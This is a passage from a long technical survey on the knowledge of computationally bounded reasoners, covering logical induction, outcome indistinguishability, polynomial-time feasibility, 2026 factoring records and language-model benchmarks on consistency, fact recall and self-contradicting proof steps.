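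There is also no general way to calculate how long a theorem's price will take to get close to 1 and stay there. Suppose a program could compute, for each sentence φ and margin ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε if φ is a theorem. One could then decide whether φ is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking whether, for some ε, the price falls to 1 − ε or below after the predicted day. If φ is a theorem, the search eventually finds a proof. If it is not, the limit of its price is below 1, so the price eventually fails the check. But no program can decide which sentences are theorems of arithmetic. *ARCHES* also notes that the theory gives no effective estimate of how much computation a reasoner will need for a task.

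Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm's running time "abysmal" but give no figure, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and prices. The algorithm finds each day's prices by trying one list of prices after another. With 100 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10²⁰⁰ lists to try. MIRI describes the method as "theoretical rather than practical" and compares it to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which is uncomputable but inspired useful methods for combining the predictions of many models.

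The stranger would like to know whether one quarter is the right probability that the smaller factor of N ends in 7. Since N is a single number, logical induction guarantees only that the price will eventually reach 0 or 1. Extending the question to a sequence of numbers is harder than it looks:

- If the numbers all have 2,048 binary digits, a trader can factor each by trial division. That could take 10³⁰⁸ steps, but this is a constant, and polynomial time allows any constant. The price must therefore approach 0 or 1 in the long run, not one quarter.
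- If the numbers get longer and an efficient program makes each one by multiplying two primes, a trader can run the same program and read off the primes. The price must again approach 0 or 1.

The price should stay near one quarter only if the numbers get longer quickly enough and come from a source that no trader can imitate. Garrabrant and colleagues say a logical inductor could take in observations, such as webcam images, as well as theorems. Challenge numbers could also arrive as observations.

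The choice of polynomial time matters less than one might expect. According to *logical inductors contain logical inductors over other complexity classes*, a logical inductor's prices on days 4, 16, 256, 65,536 and so on form a logical inductor that even exponential-time traders can't exploit. This doesn't help someone who needs an answer on a day in between, such as day 5.

### Testing choices instead of prices

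A logical inductor also has no way to concentrate on the questions that matter for a decision. Oesterheld and colleagues apply a similar test directly to choices. For each decision in a sequence, their agent picks an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It never learns what reward the other options would have given.

The agent considers a set of hypotheses, such as all those that a program can compute within a certain time. Each hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions:

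- **No overestimation.** In the long run, the average of its estimates minus its rewards is at most zero.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate infinitely often, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations. The hypothesis's record, meaning the total of rewards minus promises in these tests, must fall without limit over the rounds in which the agent rejects it.

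Suppose that in round t the agent can take either a guaranteed payoff x, which varies from round to round, or a payoff equal to the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π. If the digits are unpredictable, betting on them yields 0.5 on average. The table shows how three hypotheses perform.

| Hypothesis | Promise | Record in tests | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the certain payoff | x | always 0 | estimates must eventually be at least x |
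| Bet on the digit | 0.49 | rises by 0.01 per test on average | estimates must eventually be at least 0.49 |
| Bet on the digit | 0.90 | falls by 0.40 per test on average | the agent may reject it |

Hypotheses that promise 0.499, 0.4999 and so on push the agent's estimates up to at least 0.5 in the limit. The agent must therefore estimate at least the larger of 0.5 and x, and because it may not overestimate, it must earn that much on average. It can do so only by betting on the digit when x is below 0.5 and taking the certain payoff when x is above 0.5, with exceptions that become negligible.

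The criterion also covers cases where logical omniscience leads to a contradiction. Suppose one option pays 0.5, and the other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first option and 0 otherwise. An omniscient agent would know which option it was going to choose, and would do better by choosing the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the 0.5.

Suppose the stranger repeatedly had to choose between a fixed sum and a bet that pays $1 if the smaller factor of a new number ends in 7. Under this theory, the stranger should learn to accept 30 cents and refuse 20 cents, provided that no hypothesis in the set could predict the last digits. The theory does not determine what the stranger should do about N alone. Oesterheld and colleagues argue that no theory can determine the right odds for a bet on a single conjecture, such as Goldbach's, or the best use of ten hours on a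 particular computer. An agent that meets their criterion learns to bet at even odds on the digits of π, but may start with different odds.

### Predictions that limited testers cannot refute

Outcome indistinguishability does not use an unending sequence and allows a small error instead. Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, took the idea from cryptography, where two things count as indistinguishable if no efficient test can tell them apart. The paper concerns predictions about individuals, such as a patient's chance of recovery. A predictor passes if computationally limited testers cannot tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random according to its predictions.

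*Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) sets out the simplest version. Pick an individual x at random, and let o* be the real outcome and o a simulated one, which is 1 with the predicted probability p(x). For a class of testers D and a tolerance ε, the predictor must satisfy

|Pr[d accepts (x, o*)] − Pr[d accepts (x, o)]| ≤ ε for every tester d in D.

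This definition also applies to mathematical questions. Suppose each individual is the product of two random 1,024-bit primes, and the outcome is 1 if the smaller prime ends in 7 in decimal. A tester that could factor the products would refute a predictor that gives each one a probability of one quarter, by accepting an outcome only when it is correct. It would accept every real outcome but only 62.5% of the simulated ones, a difference of 0.375. The predictor passes if no tester in the class can get any information about the smaller prime's last digit from the product.

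An auditor who makes the products knows the answers, so they can check the predictor against a given list of testers. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 61,000 products are enough to measure the difference for each of 1,000 testers to within 0.02, with 99% confidence in all the results at once. For a million testers, about 96,000 are enough. The auditor can also set a concrete limit for each tester, such as a trillion steps, so that 10³⁰⁸ steps no longer count as feasible.

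Dwork and colleagues define a series of stricter versions that give testers more access to the predictor. For example, a tester that can see the prediction for each individual can check whether outcomes with a predicted chance of 30% occur about 30% of the time. The researchers show how to construct predictors for every version, but prove lower bounds on the computation that the stricter ones require.

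The stranger can therefore justifiably assign a probability of one quarter without waiting for any limit. But the probability is justified only for N as a typical product of two random primes, and only against the testers in the class. If the person who made N tended to choose primes ending in 7, the predictor could pass every test on random products and still give a misleading probability for N.

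### Estimates from arguments

More recent work tries to estimate mathematical quantities from arguments. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (2024) builds on a 2022 proposal by Paul Christiano and colleagues to formalise heuristic arguments, which make a conclusion plausible without proving it. A heuristic estimator would take a mathematical expression and a set of such arguments, and return an estimate. A logical inductor instead relies on track records, giving more weight to methods that have done well so far, regardless of how they reach their predictions.

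In the stranger's case, the argument would be that large primes are spread almost evenly over the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9, so about a quarter of these products should have a smaller factor ending in 7. This gives an estimate for N without earlier numbers to learn from. Another argument, for example that N's maker chose primes by a faulty method, could change the estimate. The hard part is specifying how an estimator should combine conflicting arguments. Logical induction has a precise criterion and an algorithm that provably meets it, and *Math for AI safety* still presented it in September 2026 as one answer to the problem of logical uncertainty.

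## Whether polynomial time describes what a particular machine can do

Most of the accounts so far measure feasibility by polynomial time, although strict finitists and step-counting logics use absolute limits. The choice matters because polynomial time describes how running time grows with the size of the input, while an actual AI system has fixed memory and time and faces particular questions, such as what the factors of a given number are.

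### The case for polynomial time

In *Feasibilism, Explication, and the Cobham-Edmonds Thesis*, Ladha, Luo and Tian (2026) set out the usual arguments for equating feasible computation with P and then look for stronger ones.

One argument for using polynomial time as the limit is that combinations of polynomial-time methods still take polynomial time. This isn't true of a limit of n² steps, because a program that runs an n² subroutine at each of its n² steps takes about n⁴. The polynomial-time functions are the smallest class that contains everything computable in n² steps and permits such combinations, so anyone who accepts n² steps as feasible and allows these combinations must accept every polynomial. But this reasoning resembles Wang's paradox, since each combination seems acceptable and enough of them lead to n¹⁰⁰⁰. It also fails for a machine with a fixed time limit, which may have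 time to run either of two programs but not both.

P also doesn't depend on the design of the computer. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on tapes. With several tapes it can check in about n steps whether a word reads the same backwards, but with one tape it needs about n². The set of problems solvable in n² steps therefore varies from machine to machine, while P stays the same. For a particular machine, however, a polynomial slowdown can make a calculation impractical. The general method for simulating an ordinary computer on a Turing machine turns T steps into as many as T³. At a billion steps per second, a calculation that takes one second could then take 32 billion years.

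Ladha and colleagues answer the worry about n¹⁰⁰⁰ with the history of linear programming. This is the problem of choosing n quantities to get the best total within given limits, such as deciding how much of each product to make from scarce materials to earn the most profit. In the table, L is the number of binary digits needed to write the problem down.

| Year | Method | Steps | Steps for n = 1,000, ignoring L |
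|---|---|---|---|
| 1947 | Dantzig's simplex method | 2ⁿ in the worst case | 10³⁰¹ |
| 1980 | Khachiyan's ellipsoid method | n⁴ × L | 10¹² |
| 1984 | Karmarkar's interior-point method | n^3.5 × L | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 1987 | Vaidya's first method | n³ × L | 10⁹ |
| 1989 | Vaidya's second method | n^2.5 × L | 3 × 10⁷ |
| 2020 | a method tied to matrix multiplication | about n^2.38 | 1.4 × 10⁷ |

Algorithms for factoring polynomials improved in a similar way, from n⁸ steps to n⁶ and then n³. Replacing brute-force search with any polynomial-time method seems to take a new idea, and refinements come more easily afterwards. Ladha and colleagues call this pattern a social phenomenon rather than a theorem. Some problems in P provably need n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps, but theorists constructed them for that purpose.

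They also adapt the argument Alan Turing used to justify his machine in 1936. Turing imagined a person calculating with pen and paper, and simplified that process until he arrived at the machine. If the person has only a feasible amount of paper and time, the same steps lead to a Turing machine with a feasible time limit, but the argument doesn't show that this limit is polynomial.

### Large constants and small boards

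Aaronson raises an obvious objection to equating polynomial time with efficiency. A method that takes 1.00000001ⁿ steps is exponential and one that takes n¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ steps is polynomial, yet the exponential one is faster for every input length from 2 to about 31 trillion. He replies that polynomial methods have turned out to be efficient in practice, and exponential ones inefficient, so often that theorists became comfortable with the equation. He adds that the gaps that interest them are enormous, like that between reading one 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

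That is a fair defence of a rule of thumb, but even simple tasks can break the rule. Ladha and colleagues mention the Fibonacci numbers (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ...), each the sum of the two before it. The millionth has 208,988 digits, while the input "1,000,000" has only seven. Writing out the answer takes time exponential in the length of the input, though an ordinary laptop can do it easily.

Leonid Levin described a procedure in 1973 that makes the trouble with constants much worse. It factors N by running all possible programs side by side, giving the shorter ones more time, and checking by division whatever they print. If any program factors numbers in polynomial time, then so does Levin's procedure, because it slows that program down by only a constant factor. So if factoring is in P, the stranger already has a polynomial-time method for it and knows how to run it. But if the shortest polynomial-time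 factoring program is 1,000 binary digits long, the constant is around 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and an account that equates knowledge with having a polynomial-time method would imply that the stranger has an ability nobody could ever use.

Chess on the standard board is the extreme case. Arteche (2021), in *Strict Finitism's Unrequited Love for Computational Complexity*, points out that a program could determine whether White can force a win by searching all the possible games, of which there are about 10¹²⁰. The board's size is fixed, so the number of steps is constant and the problem is officially in P. Yet at a billion games per second, the search would take about 3 × 10¹⁰³ years. Theorems about n × n boards don't rule out a shortcut on the 8 × 8 board.

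Arteche concludes that strict finitists, who care about what people and machines can physically carry out, cannot rely on complexity theory, because it is really about whether a problem has structure that makes searching unnecessary. Suppose a traveller wants a round trip that uses every road in a connected network exactly once. Euler's theorem states that such a trip exists exactly when an even number of roads meets at every town, so the traveller can check by counting the roads at each town. If the traveller instead wants to visit every *town* exactly once, nobody knows a comparable test.

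Arteche is right about chess, but the structure of a problem also matters to a particular machine. In one second, a computer with a map of 1,000 towns can apply Euler's test but can't try every possible route. Complexity theory identifies the faster method, and one can then work out whether the machine has time to run it.

### Networks of a fixed size

A program can take inputs of any length, but a circuit or neural network with a fixed number of inputs cannot. A 32-bit adder can't add 40-bit numbers, for example, but that doesn't make it faulty. Covering every length requires an infinite family of devices, one for each length. Theorists call such a family a non-uniform model.

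Ladha and colleagues argue that feasible computation cannot be non-uniform. A non-uniform family can use a different device for each input length n, and each device might simply always answer "yes" or always answer "no". Every infinite list of yeses and noes gives such a family, and there are more of these lists than programs, so some families answer questions that no program can answer, even though each device is trivial. If one polynomial-time program has to design all the devices, device families can solve exactly the problems in P.

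This is a good reason to leave arbitrary families out of a definition of feasibility, but someone with a single network has no family to classify. A language model is less rigid than an adder because it can write out intermediate steps and run other programs, and so spend more computation on a longer question. That makes it more like a program with a limit on steps and memory, but the limit is still a number rather than a polynomial.

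### Typical cases

A problem lies outside P if every method for solving it takes more than polynomial time on some inputs, but a particular machine may never receive those inputs. In linear programming, for example, Victor Klee and George Minty constructed problems in 1972 with n variables on which the simplex method takes about 2ⁿ steps. The simplex method usually finishes quickly on problems from industry, though, and companies still use it. Khachiyan's method was the first with a polynomial guarantee, but it was too slow for practical work, so anyone who chose between the two by complexity class would have chosen the wrong one.

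It is easy to find a factor of most whole numbers, since about 73% are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. Cryptographers multiply two large random primes because nearly all such products seem hard to factor. A proof that P ≠ NP would not confirm this, because it would show only that some NP problems are hard on some inputs, and factoring might not be one of those problems.

### Coins and quantum computers

Many fast methods make random choices. BPP is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a method can answer in polynomial time with at least a two-thirds chance of being right on each input. Repeating the method and taking the majority answer can make the chance of error as small as we like. Every problem in P is in BPP. Most computer scientists expect the two classes to be equal, but nobody had proved it when Ladha and colleagues wrote in July 2026.

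They use the open question of whether P equals BPP to argue that philosophical analysis cannot establish the Cobham–Edmonds thesis. Suppose an argument as convincing as Turing's showed that feasible computation corresponds to P. If the imagined person also had a coin to toss, the same argument should show that feasible computation corresponds to BPP. They say that an argument precise enough for both cases would reveal whether the coin makes a difference, and so would settle whether P equals BPP. This seems too strong, because one might define two kinds of feasibility correctly without knowing whether they coincide, just as astronomers could correctly identify the morning star and the evening star before anyone knew that they were one planet. Still, the example makes clear that P is not the only candidate for defining feasible computation.

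Whether a particular machine can run a test in practice depends more on the number of rounds than on the test's complexity class. Gary Miller's 1975 primality test makes no random choices, but its guarantee depended on a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove that hypothesis in November 2026, so the condition no longer matters. In its usual form the test tries every whole number up to 2(ln N)², or about 4 million rounds for a 2,048-bit prime. With the school method of multiplication, that would take over a month on a machine that does a billion single-digit multiplications per second. People who need primes generally prefer Rabin's randomised version, which takes about 16 seconds for twenty rounds and leaves a tiny chance of error.

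Quantum computers make a larger difference. If somebody builds one big enough to run Shor's algorithm on N, only its owner will be able to feasibly find the factors. Aaronson considers it an advantage of polynomial time that it reflects a difference of this size. Levin doubts that anyone can build a useful quantum computer, because reasonable machines should be able to simulate one another with only a polynomial loss. The mathematician Gil Kalai also doubts it, but for physical reasons, and takes this to support Levin's premise. Which machines count as reasonable thus depends partly on physics.

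### The factoring records

From 2020 until late summer 2026, the longest RSA challenge number anyone had publicly factored had 829 binary digits. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, 2026) reports that Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 digits on September 3 with the coding agent Devin, and Weis reached 896 on September 19. The agents did not need a new factoring method; they adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines.

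Leaving out smaller terms, the number field sieve takes about

exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

steps. The table uses this formula to compare the work with that of the 2020 record.

| Binary digits | Work relative to 829 digits | Public status |
|---|---|---|
| 829 | 1 | record in 2020 |
| 862 | 2.6 | record on September 3, 2026 |
| 896 | 6.7 | record on September 19, 2026 |
| 1,024 | 200 | unfactored |
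| 2,048 | 230 billion | unfactored |

The limit of public factoring rose by 67 digits in 16 days, after six years without change. The known complexity of factoring did not change, since there was still no published polynomial-time method. Weis said that 1,024-digit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large fleets of graphics processors. Nobody could have inferred this from the complexity class.

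The computing power available to machines also grows. *Agentic inference capacity grew 4.6× in a year* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents multiplied by 4.6 in the year to mid-2026, largely because of newer chips, though Epoch AI expects growth to slow. What a machine gains from 4.6 times the capacity depends on its method. With an n² method it can handle inputs about 2.1 times as long, and with an n³ method about 1.7 times as long. With the sieve it could go from 896 binary digits to about 952, and with a 2ⁿ method it can handle inputs only two symbols longer. Factoring a number as long as N takes 35 billion times as much computation as factoring RSA-896, and capacity would take 16 years to grow by that factor even if it multiplied by 4.6 every year.

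In October 2026 the reverse happened, when a theoretical limit changed without changing what any machine could do. The limit concerned satisfiability, the problem of finding out whether some assignment of truth values makes a propositional formula true. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, every method for this problem takes exponential time in the worst case. The hypothesis is false, because an OpenAI model found a method whose running time grows more slowly (Cook 2026, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*). But Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the method tries every assignment unless the formula has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That number has 39,457 digits, and no computer could store a formula that large.

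### Where P versus NP stands

Nobody had published a solution to P versus NP by November 28, 2026, when *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) described speculation that AI companies were withholding results. *117 Agents, 457 Checked Lemmas and No Answer Yet* (Maier, 2026) notes that three proven barriers rule out whole families of proof techniques.

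On November 23, Anthropic and OpenAI separately proved Leslie Valiant's conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. The conjecture concerns the permanent of a square table of numbers, which is like the determinant but with every minus sign changed to a plus. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that no polynomial number of additions and multiplications is enough to compute the permanent. His confidence that P ≠ NP had dropped from 97% to 95% when the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted, and the new proofs raised it to 96%.

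Even this proof is of little use for judging what a particular machine can do. Anthropic's lower bound for an n × n table is exp(c × (ln n)^(4/3)) for an unspecified constant c. If c were 1, a 100 × 100 table would need at least about 2,100 operations, fewer than the table's 10,000 entries. The best known method takes about 2¹⁰⁰ operations. A proof that P ≠ NP could leave a similar gap between the proven lower bound and the best known method.

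A proof that P = NP might have just as little practical effect. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha told Basu and Sabin that it would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, "though not necessarily broken in practice". *Respect the P v NP Problem* (June 2026) argued that, even without such a proof, AI was already delivering most of the good consequences of P = NP while codes remained unbroken.

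The news about codes has since become less clear. On December 2, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems in use, but that the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies did not publish the discoveries. A day later, Tangermann (2026) noted that no AI company had announced a method for breaking RSA, despite the article's headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols*.

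Several results about limited reasoners depend on how these questions turn out.

| Result | If P = NP | If P ≠ NP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard logics of knowledge fail Artemov and Kuznets's strong test | the argument collapses | it stands |
| The same logics fail the weak test | the argument collapses | it still needs NP ≠ coNP |
| PV₁ cannot prove the 2004 primality test correct | the argument collapses | it still needs factoring to be hard |
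| The stranger cannot feasibly factor N | a polynomial-time method exists, perhaps too slow to use | still unproved |
| Buss's witnessing theorem | no change | no change |
| Logical inductors exist | no change | no change |

### What would settle the disagreement

Part of the disagreement is about purpose, which no theorem can settle. To know what a machine can do now, one needs to know its computing resources. But the resources available to attackers will change over twenty years, so anyone encrypting a secret that must last that long needs to know how the work of breaking the encryption grows with key length. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports the US National Security Agency's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

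The mathematical part would need a different kind of theorem from P ≠ NP, such as one showing that no circuit with fewer than 2¹⁰⁰ logic gates can factor more than one in a million products of two random 1,024-bit primes. This theorem would apply to typical cases at a fixed length, and would cover neural networks as well as programs. It has to be about many products because a tiny circuit can factor any single product if one of its prime factors is built in. Nobody has proved anything close to it.

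Without such a theorem, the best guide to what a particular machine can do is a forecast that combines the growth formula for the best published method with a measurement of how much computation that method took on the largest case anyone has solved. The forecast needs the measurement to give a running time in hours, and the formula to extend it to longer numbers. It holds only if nobody has a better method, and outsiders have had less reason to assume that since December 2.

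## What tests of language models show about bounded knowledge

Any forecast of what a machine can work out assumes that the machine behaves much the same way each time, but language models often don't. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, usually choosing each piece at random from likely continuations, so it may answer the same question correctly once and wrongly the next. The answer can also change with the wording of the question and with how much the model writes before answering. This raises the second point on which the accounts disagree, which is whether "what the system knows" is definite enough to be a standard for judging the system.

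### Right once and right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) put 544 easy questions to 18 models. One shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants. The best of them reached 92.4% on this stricter measure. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, identifies that model as GPT-6.2 Astra.

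Much of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The results also don't show how often models fail at easy questions in general, because the researchers built each family from a question that at least one model had already got wrong. They are also weak evidence about inference, since 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception.

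Tests of language models raise a problem for the soundness condition in algorithmic knowledge, under which an agent knows something only if its algorithm never wrongly answers "yes". Under that condition, a model that miscounts mugs once in fifty tries would never know how many there are. Halpern and Pucella's notion of reliability fits better because it allows for occasional errors.

The strongest models answer few questions inconsistently. *EarthRecord* (2026) put 226 questions about satellite images to several models three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, wrong all three times on 20, and inconsistent, with both right and wrong answers, on only 13. The weaker GPT-6 Luna was inconsistent on 100. A single run may not show such differences. In *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026), the margins of error for GPT-6 Astra's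 and GPT-6 Sol's first-run scores overlapped, but Astra solved all 25 problems in all three runs, while Sol solved only 16 of them in all three.

Rewording questions has little effect on average. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) gave eight models a questionnaire ten times in its original wording and ten times in paraphrase, and the average scores were almost identical. But rewording can still change a model's answer to a particular question. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) describes how the small model Qwen3-8B handled a multiple-choice question: if √(x + 2) = 2, what is (x + 2)²? It chose a wrong option for the original wording and the right one for all seven rewordings. Unlike the two questions in Stalnaker's puzzle about 1591, which require different amounts of work, these wordings all require the same calculation, so the amount of work does not explain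 why the answers differed.

### Recognising an answer and producing it

The stranger can check a proposed factor of N but cannot find one. Language models show a similar gap for plain facts that require no calculation.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, invented 150 facts, such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease, and trained eight open models on sentences that stated them. The models learned to confirm the facts before they could produce them. After further training on unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to confirm them. Models retrained on a changed version of a fact gave the new answer but confirmed both the new and old ones.

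The same gap appears in larger commercial models. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 produced the right score half the time, but it accepted a correct score 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Suppose Alice remembers a score correctly, Bob misremembers it, and they ask the model about each version separately. If its two answers are independent, it accepts only Alice's version 70% of the time, both versions 10%, neither 18%, and only Bob's 2%.

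Algorithmic knowledge allows for this gap because it defines knowledge separately for each sentence. For the same reason, it counts the stranger as knowing that p divides N, even though a correct "yes" shows only that the stranger can divide. The score of an old game can't be calculated, so a model that reliably tells right scores from wrong ones must have retained some information about the scores.

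An agent that accepts both an old and a new answer is harder to model. If the answers are incompatible, accounts of knowledge based on lists or algorithms can describe such an agent, but those based on awareness or impossible worlds can do so only if the agent considers no genuinely possible world. Accepting both answers was not especially illogical, though, because the language models were not trained on anything indicating that the old answer was wrong.

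*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that models trained only to solve problems became only slightly better at judging solutions, and sometimes became worse. An auditor who has tested a model for one of these abilities should therefore not assume it has the other.

### What a model stores and what it says

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, give separate definitions of storing a fact and knowing it. They ask each question eight times and write g(q) for the share of gradable answers to question q that are correct. A model then

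- encodes a fact if g(q) > ½ for at least one of two prompts that reproduce the source text up to the missing answer;
- knows the fact if g(q) > ½ for all four ordinary questions about it.

Two of the four questions follow the order of the source text, and two reverse it. For example, one question might ask where the band Oasis played their first gig, and another might ask which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk club.

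The researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and graded about 4.5 million answers. The strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26% to 34% when they had to answer immediately. GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it encoded when questions were in the original direction and 74% when they were reversed. The reversed questions were no harder than the original ones in multiple-choice form. Changing the phrasing made no significant difference in any of 104 comparisons.

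The figures for encoding and knowing differ so much partly because encoding requires the model to succeed on some question, while knowing requires it to succeed on every question. Both definitions are precise, and either could be useful. The first suits someone worried that a model might reveal a secret, since a single prompt could bring it out. Someone who relies on the model for medical facts needs the second, because the model must answer every reasonable question.

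The reverse questions are a problem for theories that identify knowledge by its content. Both questions about Oasis concern the same fact and the same topic, so neither a possible-worlds theory nor a theory of topics explains why a model can answer only one of them. Stalnaker's idea of fragmented beliefs describes this pattern well, but it does not predict which questions a model will fail.

A language model may store some information that it never outputs. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on about 1,700 questions. They paired correct answers with incorrect ones and measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. One kind of score used the model's output probabilities, and another came from a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. Measured knowledge was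 on average 40% higher with the classifier than with the output probabilities (57% higher for Gemma and 14% for Llama).

For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 tries. The researchers had to supply that answer. A knowledge extractor in cryptography is not given the answer, and one that sampled 1,000 answers from the model and let the classifier choose would not extract these facts. The ranking also may not come entirely from the model's knowledge, because the classifier was itself trained on about 2,000 other questions.

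### Time to reason

Many recent models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, this let such models recover 40% to 65% of the facts that they encoded but could not recall immediately, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they did not encode. Even with reasoning, the strongest models failed to recall 11% to 12% of all the facts.

This supports Duc's proposal to attach a time to each claim of knowledge. A model may not know where Oasis first played if it has to answer at once, but may know if it can write a few hundred words first. The role of the extra time is less clear, since recalling the name of a club requires no chain of deductions.

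In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. In one experiment, they replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the phrase "Let me think", repeated until it was as long as the original. This filler raised accuracy from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on one set of questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The model's own reasoning helped more, mainly because the model recalled related facts that led it to the answer. When one of those facts was false, the final answer was more likely to be wrong.

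Logics that count inferences cannot easily explain these results, because the filler contains no inferences and still helps. The results also conflict with Duc's assumption that more time never reduces what an agent can know. On one set of questions, filler helped up to 2,048 tokens (short pieces of text), but performance declined at 4,096 tokens and beyond. Because the filler was meaningless text, this decline does not show that reasoning has a similar limit.

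Davidson and colleagues found that raising the reasoning effort barely changed how often GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 produced the right fact. They compared levels of effort, whereas *Thinking to Recall* compared reasoning with no reasoning, so the two findings may be compatible if a small amount of reasoning provides most of the benefit.

A claim about what a model knows can therefore be definite if it specifies the questions, the number of tries, the share that must be right and the amount of reasoning allowed. For example, an auditor can test whether a model, without reasoning, answers all four questions about a fact correctly more than half the time, but the result applies only under those conditions.

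### Steps that a model itself rejects

Logical knowledge should be easier to measure, because two of a model's assertions may contradict each other whatever the facts are. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) bases a measure of "epistemic stability" on the idea that asserting one thing commits the speaker to asserting others. For instance, someone who says that Paris is the capital of France is committed to saying that Paris is in France.

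The measure compares a model's answers on two related tasks. Let f be the share of answers on one task that conflict with some answer on the other. The epistemic stability index is

1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6,

which is 1 if there are no conflicts and 0 if every answer conflicts with another. The number 5 is an adjustable setting that makes small amounts of conflict count for more.

Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested language models on 300 problems in propositional logic. The models wrote proofs in a simple notation, where each step states that one formula follows from up to five others, and a program checked every step. The researchers then took one faulty step from each proof that contained a logical error and asked the model that wrote it whether the step was valid.

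All nine models rejected every one of their own faulty steps, gave a counterexample, and rated the errors as trivial or easy. For example, GPT-5.2 had inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", but it reliably recognised the mistake when asked about it separately. The table gives results for six of the nine models.

| Model | Correct proofs | Proofs with a step the model rejects | Stability index |
|---|---|---|---|
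| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 61 of 300 (20%) | 0.61 |
| GPT-5.2 | 53% | 58 of 300 (19%) | 0.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44% | 91 of 300 (30%) | 0.48 |
| GPT-5 | 37% | 160 of 300 (53%) | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33% | 161 of 300 (54%) | 0.27 |
| o3 | 22% | 79 of 300 (26%) | 0.53 |

The paper treats the index as a probability and gives GPT-5.2 a "nearly 40% chance" of contradicting itself in a given proof. That figure is too high because the index uses a logarithm; GPT-5.2 actually contradicted itself in 19% of proofs. The index also doesn't measure competence. The older o3 wrote fewer correct proofs than GPT-5 but scores much better, because most of its failures involved something other than self-contradiction, such as unreadable notation.

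These results fit Bjerring and Skipper's view that a question can prompt an inference. But their logic, like other logics that count steps, describes an agent that may stop too early but never takes an invalid step. The models made errors in the middle of a proof, on steps that they could judge correctly.

Such slips are another reason easy steps don't add up to omniscience. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that GPT-5.2 made about 0.9 logical errors per hundred lines of proof, and GPT-5 about 4. If errors were independent, GPT-5.2 would write a hundred lines without an error about 40% of the time, and GPT-5 less than 2% of the time. These percentages are rough because errors tend to occur in the same proofs.

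The test doesn't show that the models held two conflicting beliefs. Arkoudas and Batzoglou assume that each answer is the one the model would normally give, but some faulty steps may have been random errors that the model wouldn't repeat if it wrote the proof again. The models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may do better.

### Familiar and unfamiliar puzzles

A model that solves a puzzle may have worked it out or recognised it. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, tried to separate the two with puzzles about what people can infer from one another's knowledge. In one, a coach gives each of ten gymnasts a list of which other gymnasts reached the final, and announces that at least one did. Your list shows one finalist, and she immediately says that she knows her own result. She could know it only if her list showed no finalists, so you did not reach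 the final.

The researchers wrote 1,400 puzzles, using three classic stories and four new ones. In half the puzzles, each person sees everyone else's status, and a short formula gives the answer. In the other half, each person sees only a random selection of the others, so the solver has to go through the possible worlds and rule them out round by round.

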